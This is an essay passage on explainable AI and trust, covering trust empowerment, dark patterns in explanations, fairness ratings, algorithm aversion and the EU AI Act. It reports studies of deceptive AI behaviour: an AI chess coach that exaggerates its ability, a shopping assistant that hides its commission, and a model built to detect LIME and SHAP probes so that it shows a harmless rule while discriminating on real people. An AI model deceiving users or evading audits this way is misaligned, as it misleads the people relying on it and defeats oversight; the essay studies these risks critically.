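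*Thinking about Trust* (Marsh, Atele-Williams and colleagues, 2020) develops the distinction between trust enforcement and trust empowerment that Atf and Lewis's review also draws. A search engine that ranks pages by a secret formula enforces trust, because the ranking in effect prescribes how much people should trust each page. A search engine that empowered people would ask what mattered to them, show why each page matched and leave the judgement to them. Marsh and colleagues argue that people should decide for themselves because they take the risk.

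A system that predicts which students will drop out could push users to trust it by showing a "high risk" label beside a badge saying that 200 universities use the software. It could instead help users judge the label by showing how often its warnings about similar students had been right, which facts it had used, and what information it lacked.

It is harder to test whether a design enables judgement. *Reflections on Measuring the Trust Empowerment Potential of a Digital Environment*, a 2013 paper by Dwyer, Anirban Basu and Stephen Marsh, rejects a rise in trust as the measure, because distrust may be the better choice. It also rejects checking whether people made the "right" choice, on the grounds that trust is personal. In *To Trust or Distrust*, Dwyer and Marsh (2016) propose asking whether, after using the system, people feel less uncertain about what to do.

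But persuasion also reduces uncertainty. In one of Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, advice from an AI that was usually wrong made people far more confident. These people would count as empowered under Dwyer and Marsh's measure. Dwyer and Marsh's reluctance to judge people's choices makes sense for online dating, where people want different things, but whether a mole is a melanoma has a right answer. For questions like that, researchers can test whether a design helps people accept right advice and reject wrong advice.

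Weighing evidence also takes time. An officer with forty warnings to review may reasonably want a competent person to say how far to trust them. An independent auditor's accuracy figure might be more useful than a page of evidence, even though the auditor would be telling the officer how much to trust the system.

### Deliberate manipulation and unintended harm

A dark pattern is an interface that deliberately tricks people for someone else's benefit. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2019), in *Dark Patterns of Explainability, Transparency, and User Control for Intelligent Systems*, took five known types and imagined how companies could apply them to explanations:

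| Type | Imagined example |
|---|---|
| Nagging | Clicking "Why was this recommended to me?" also opens an advertiser's page |
| Obstruction | A vague phrase such as "based on factors such as" hides the use of someone's relationship status |
| Sneaking | A map explains a route by listing shops along the way |
| Interface interference | Opening an explanation on a booking site starts a countdown on the price |
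| Forced action | A shop explains its recommendation only after the customer places an order |

These examples show what companies could do, but not how often they do it. Many of the examples would discourage people from reading explanations and might annoy users more than they raise trust.

Chromik and colleagues acknowledge that honest designers face a dilemma. An explanation that lists hundreds of factors will overwhelm people, while one that lists only a few may give a false picture of the model. Either could look like a dark pattern, so an outsider can't identify deception from an explanation's length alone.

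*Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) explores a platform that would show advertising alongside explanations of automated decisions, and warns that this could create a commercial motive for deception, with explanations steering people towards choices that benefit a third party. For example, a rejected borrower might learn that a professional certificate would have changed the decision, and see an advertisement for the course. The advertisement may help the borrower, but it also gives the platform a reason to favour explanations that advertisers will pay for.

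Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) warn in *Rethinking Explainable AI* that research on what people find satisfying can also help someone who wants to deceive them. In *Being Trustworthy is Not Enough*, Banovic, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested deception with 120 people who played chess with suggestions from two AI coaches. One coach was competent, and the other was incompetent but exaggerated its ability. The players could not reliably tell which coach deserved their trust, and they misplaced it in the incompetent one. The study measured trust by how often people followed each coach's suggestions, so the result concerns reliance and not only opinion.

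Explanations can also mislead people unintentionally. Upol Ehsan and Mark Riedl call such cases explainability pitfalls in *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021). In their example, people judged robots that explained themselves in different ways. One robot displayed numbers from its calculations without explaining them. People could not learn from the numbers why the robot had acted, but they took them as a sign of intelligence and trusted the robot more, including people with a background in AI.

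*HIVE* (2021), a study of explanations for image-recognition systems, reported a similar problem. Participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing, and they preferred a model with explanations to one without. The researchers were testing existing methods and were not trying to deceive anyone.

Intention matters to a regulator deciding whether to punish a company, but not to the person who was misled. An accident can also become a dark pattern if a company discovers that meaningless numbers make customers trust its product and keeps them for that reason. Showing people explanations of wrong predictions and checking whether they notice the errors could expose both accidental and deliberate harm without proof of intent.

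### Who gains when trust rises

The people who benefit from trust are often not the ones who pay for misplaced trust:

| | If the system deserves the trust | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | More sales | More sales, until customers discover the errors |
| Employer | Better or faster decisions | Faster decisions with hidden mistakes |
| User | Less work and fewer mistakes | Less work, but possible blame for mistakes |
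| Person decided about | Fewer wrong decisions | Wrong decisions that nobody questions |

The vendor's short-term gain is about the same in both columns, so higher sales are weak evidence that anyone else has benefited. The outcome varies most for the person the decision is about, who may never see the system or fill in a questionnaire about it.

Chromik and colleagues describe a bank that uses software to judge whether people can repay a loan. To protect its reputation, the bank might show its employees only reasons that nobody could dispute. An employee who trusted those reasons would have no cause to question a refusal, and nobody else would be in a position to notice a mistake that hurt the applicant.

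Conflicts of interest can also make it unwise to trust a competent system. *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (2024), by Manzini, Keeling and other researchers at Google and Google DeepMind, argues that justified trust depends on alignment as well as competence. A shopping assistant might be excellent at finding products and still recommend the one that earns its developer the most commission. Its explanation of the product's features could be accurate without revealing the commission.

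### The case for raising trust

The case for trust as a goal begins with the harm people suffer when they reject good advice. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported experiments on what they called algorithm aversion. In one task, participants used information from business students' applications to predict how well the students had done. Those who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to bet on it than those who had not, even when they had seen it do better than a person. They lost confidence in the algorithm more quickly than in a human forecaster who made the same mistake. If student-support officers react this way, they will miss students the system could have helped them find.

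More recent work describes the same problem. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025) concludes from earlier experiments that people can fail to trust a trustworthy system. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that unfaithful or overly complex explanations can make people doubt useful outputs and keep them from adopting a system that would improve results. The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study would have been more accurate if they had followed more of the AI's good advice.

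Defenders of trust as a goal can also point out that every design affects how much people trust a system, whether it shows a bare prediction, a confidence figure or a paragraph of reasons. Since designers have to choose one, they can reasonably choose the one that gets a good system used.

This argument works when the advice is good enough and people are using too little of it. A design that raised those dermatologists' acceptance of right and wrong advice by the same amount would have corrected about 2.4 mistakes for every new one it caused. That would be worthwhile unless each new mistake did more than 2.4 times as much harm as each corrected one would have done.

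In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people often gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. A designer who assumes that users are too suspicious of algorithms may therefore make overreliance worse.

Designers can also reduce aversion without making explanations more flattering. Dietvorst and colleagues reported in 2018 that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm, and more satisfied with the process, if they could adjust its forecasts even slightly. Designers could also show doctors their own record beside the AI's on similar cases. This may raise doctors' trust in an AI with a better record by giving them a good reason for it, and would lower their trust in a worse one.

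Trust may still be a reasonable goal when people are deciding whether to try a system. An auditor could first establish that the system is good, and an employer could then encourage staff to use it.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argued in 2022 that people are owed explanations of the rules institutions apply to them, because they need those explanations to represent their own interests. A rejected loan applicant who doesn't know the rules can't plan around them or object to them. If she is right, explanations can be justified even when experiments find no gain in accuracy.

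But this argument supports giving people true reasons rather than increasing their trust. A borrower is owed an accurate explanation, and whether they leave angry or satisfied doesn't change whether they received one.

### People subject to automated decisions

Someone whom a bank has refused a loan has no advice to accept or reject, so the usual measures of reliance don't apply. The nearest equivalent is whether people contest wrong decisions and accept right ones. Suppose a bank refuses 100 applicants, 30 of them wrongly, and tries three approaches:

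| Explanation | Wrongly refused people who appeal | Rightly refused people who appeal | Total appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 30 | 21 of 70 | 36 |
| Reassuring | 6 of 30 | 7 of 70 | 13 |
| Specific | 24 of 30 | 14 of 70 | 38 |

The reassuring explanation is that an advanced system has considered each application carefully. It leads to the fewest appeals and might also get the highest fairness ratings, but 24 of the people wrongly refused never challenge the decision. The specific explanation lists the facts the system used, so an applicant can see that it counted a debt they never had. This explanation leads to the most appeals, most of them justified.

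This test needs a definition of a wrong decision, because a bank may correctly apply unjust rules. An applicant who challenges those rules has not misunderstood the explanation, so researchers should not count the appeal as an error.

Most research on people subject to automated decisions has measured how fair the decisions seem to them. In 2018 Reuben Binns and colleagues asked people to judge imaginary automated decisions, such as those about loans, promotions and car insurance. They compared four kinds of explanation: how much each fact counted, what change would have reversed the result, a similar past case, and statistics about people in the same groups. When each person saw only one kind, the kind of explanation made no clear difference to how just the decisions seemed. When people could compare several kinds, decisions explained by a similar case seemed less just. Real applicants usually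 receive one kind of explanation, so the first result is closer to their situation.

In a 2023 study by Mireia Yurrita and colleagues, 267 people rated an imaginary loan decision. Explanations improved their ratings of how fairly the bank had informed them, and the chance to contest the decision improved their ratings of the procedure. Human oversight had no detectable effect. Because the decisions were imaginary, as in Binns and colleagues' experiments, the results do not show whether explanations help people overturn real mistakes.

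Ratings of fairness are also easy to exploit. In 2019 Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues showed how a company could "fairwash" an unfair model. They searched for simple rules that closely matched the model's decisions but treated groups more equally than the model did. A company could publish those rules as its explanation, and an applicant who read them would see little to object to.

In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues showed how to make LIME and SHAP give misleading explanations. Both methods test a model on altered copies of cases. These copies often look unlike any real person, so they built a model that detected them. The model discriminated by race on real people but used a harmless rule on the copies, so the explanations could point to the harmless rule.

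Even an honest explanation of one decision may not reveal discrimination. An applicant may learn that a bank rejected them because their income was too low, without learning that it approved people of another race with the same income. Finding that pattern requires data on many applicants, which an auditor can examine but an individual usually can't.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 treats trust as a matter of public policy. *Keep Trusting*, a 2024 paper by Giacomo Zanotti and colleagues, traces the proposal for the Act to the EU's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* of 2019. According to its first article, the Act aims to promote the uptake of trustworthy AI, but its main requirements concern what people can understand and do.

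The strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, which include many of those used for credit scoring, recruitment and university admissions. It is less clear whether the Act covers a system that only warns support staff about possible dropouts. Three articles deal most directly with explanations and reliance:

- Article 13 requires providers to make a system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover its accuracy and its known limitations.
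- Article 14 requires a design that allows effective human oversight. The people in charge must be able to interpret the output, override it and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely automatically on a system's output or to rely on it too much.
- Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, and they believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

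The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. As adopted, it set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of the high-risk rules and 2 August 2027 for those covering AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. The current consolidated text will show whether the dates have changed.

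None of the three articles covers whether users say they trust a system. Articles 13 and 14 come close to making appropriate reliance a goal, since they call for people to be able to use the output properly and reject it when necessary. But people who are aware of automation bias may still fail to resist it, and Article 14 does not limit overreliance or require an experiment to measure it. A provider could train staff about the bias and still supply explanations that made it worse.

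Article 86 comes closer to meeting the needs of people affected by decisions, but it leaves the explanation to the organisation that made the decision, which may not want appeals. Chromik and colleagues warned in 2019 that a legal duty to explain could lead to explanations that, like cookie notices, comply with a rule without helping anyone.

The EU's Court of Justice set a more demanding standard in February 2025, in a ruling under the EU's data protection law. A customer in Austria had been refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that people in this position are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It linked this right to people's ability to contest the decision, so an explanation that described some other procedure would not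 meet the standard, however much the customer liked or trusted it.
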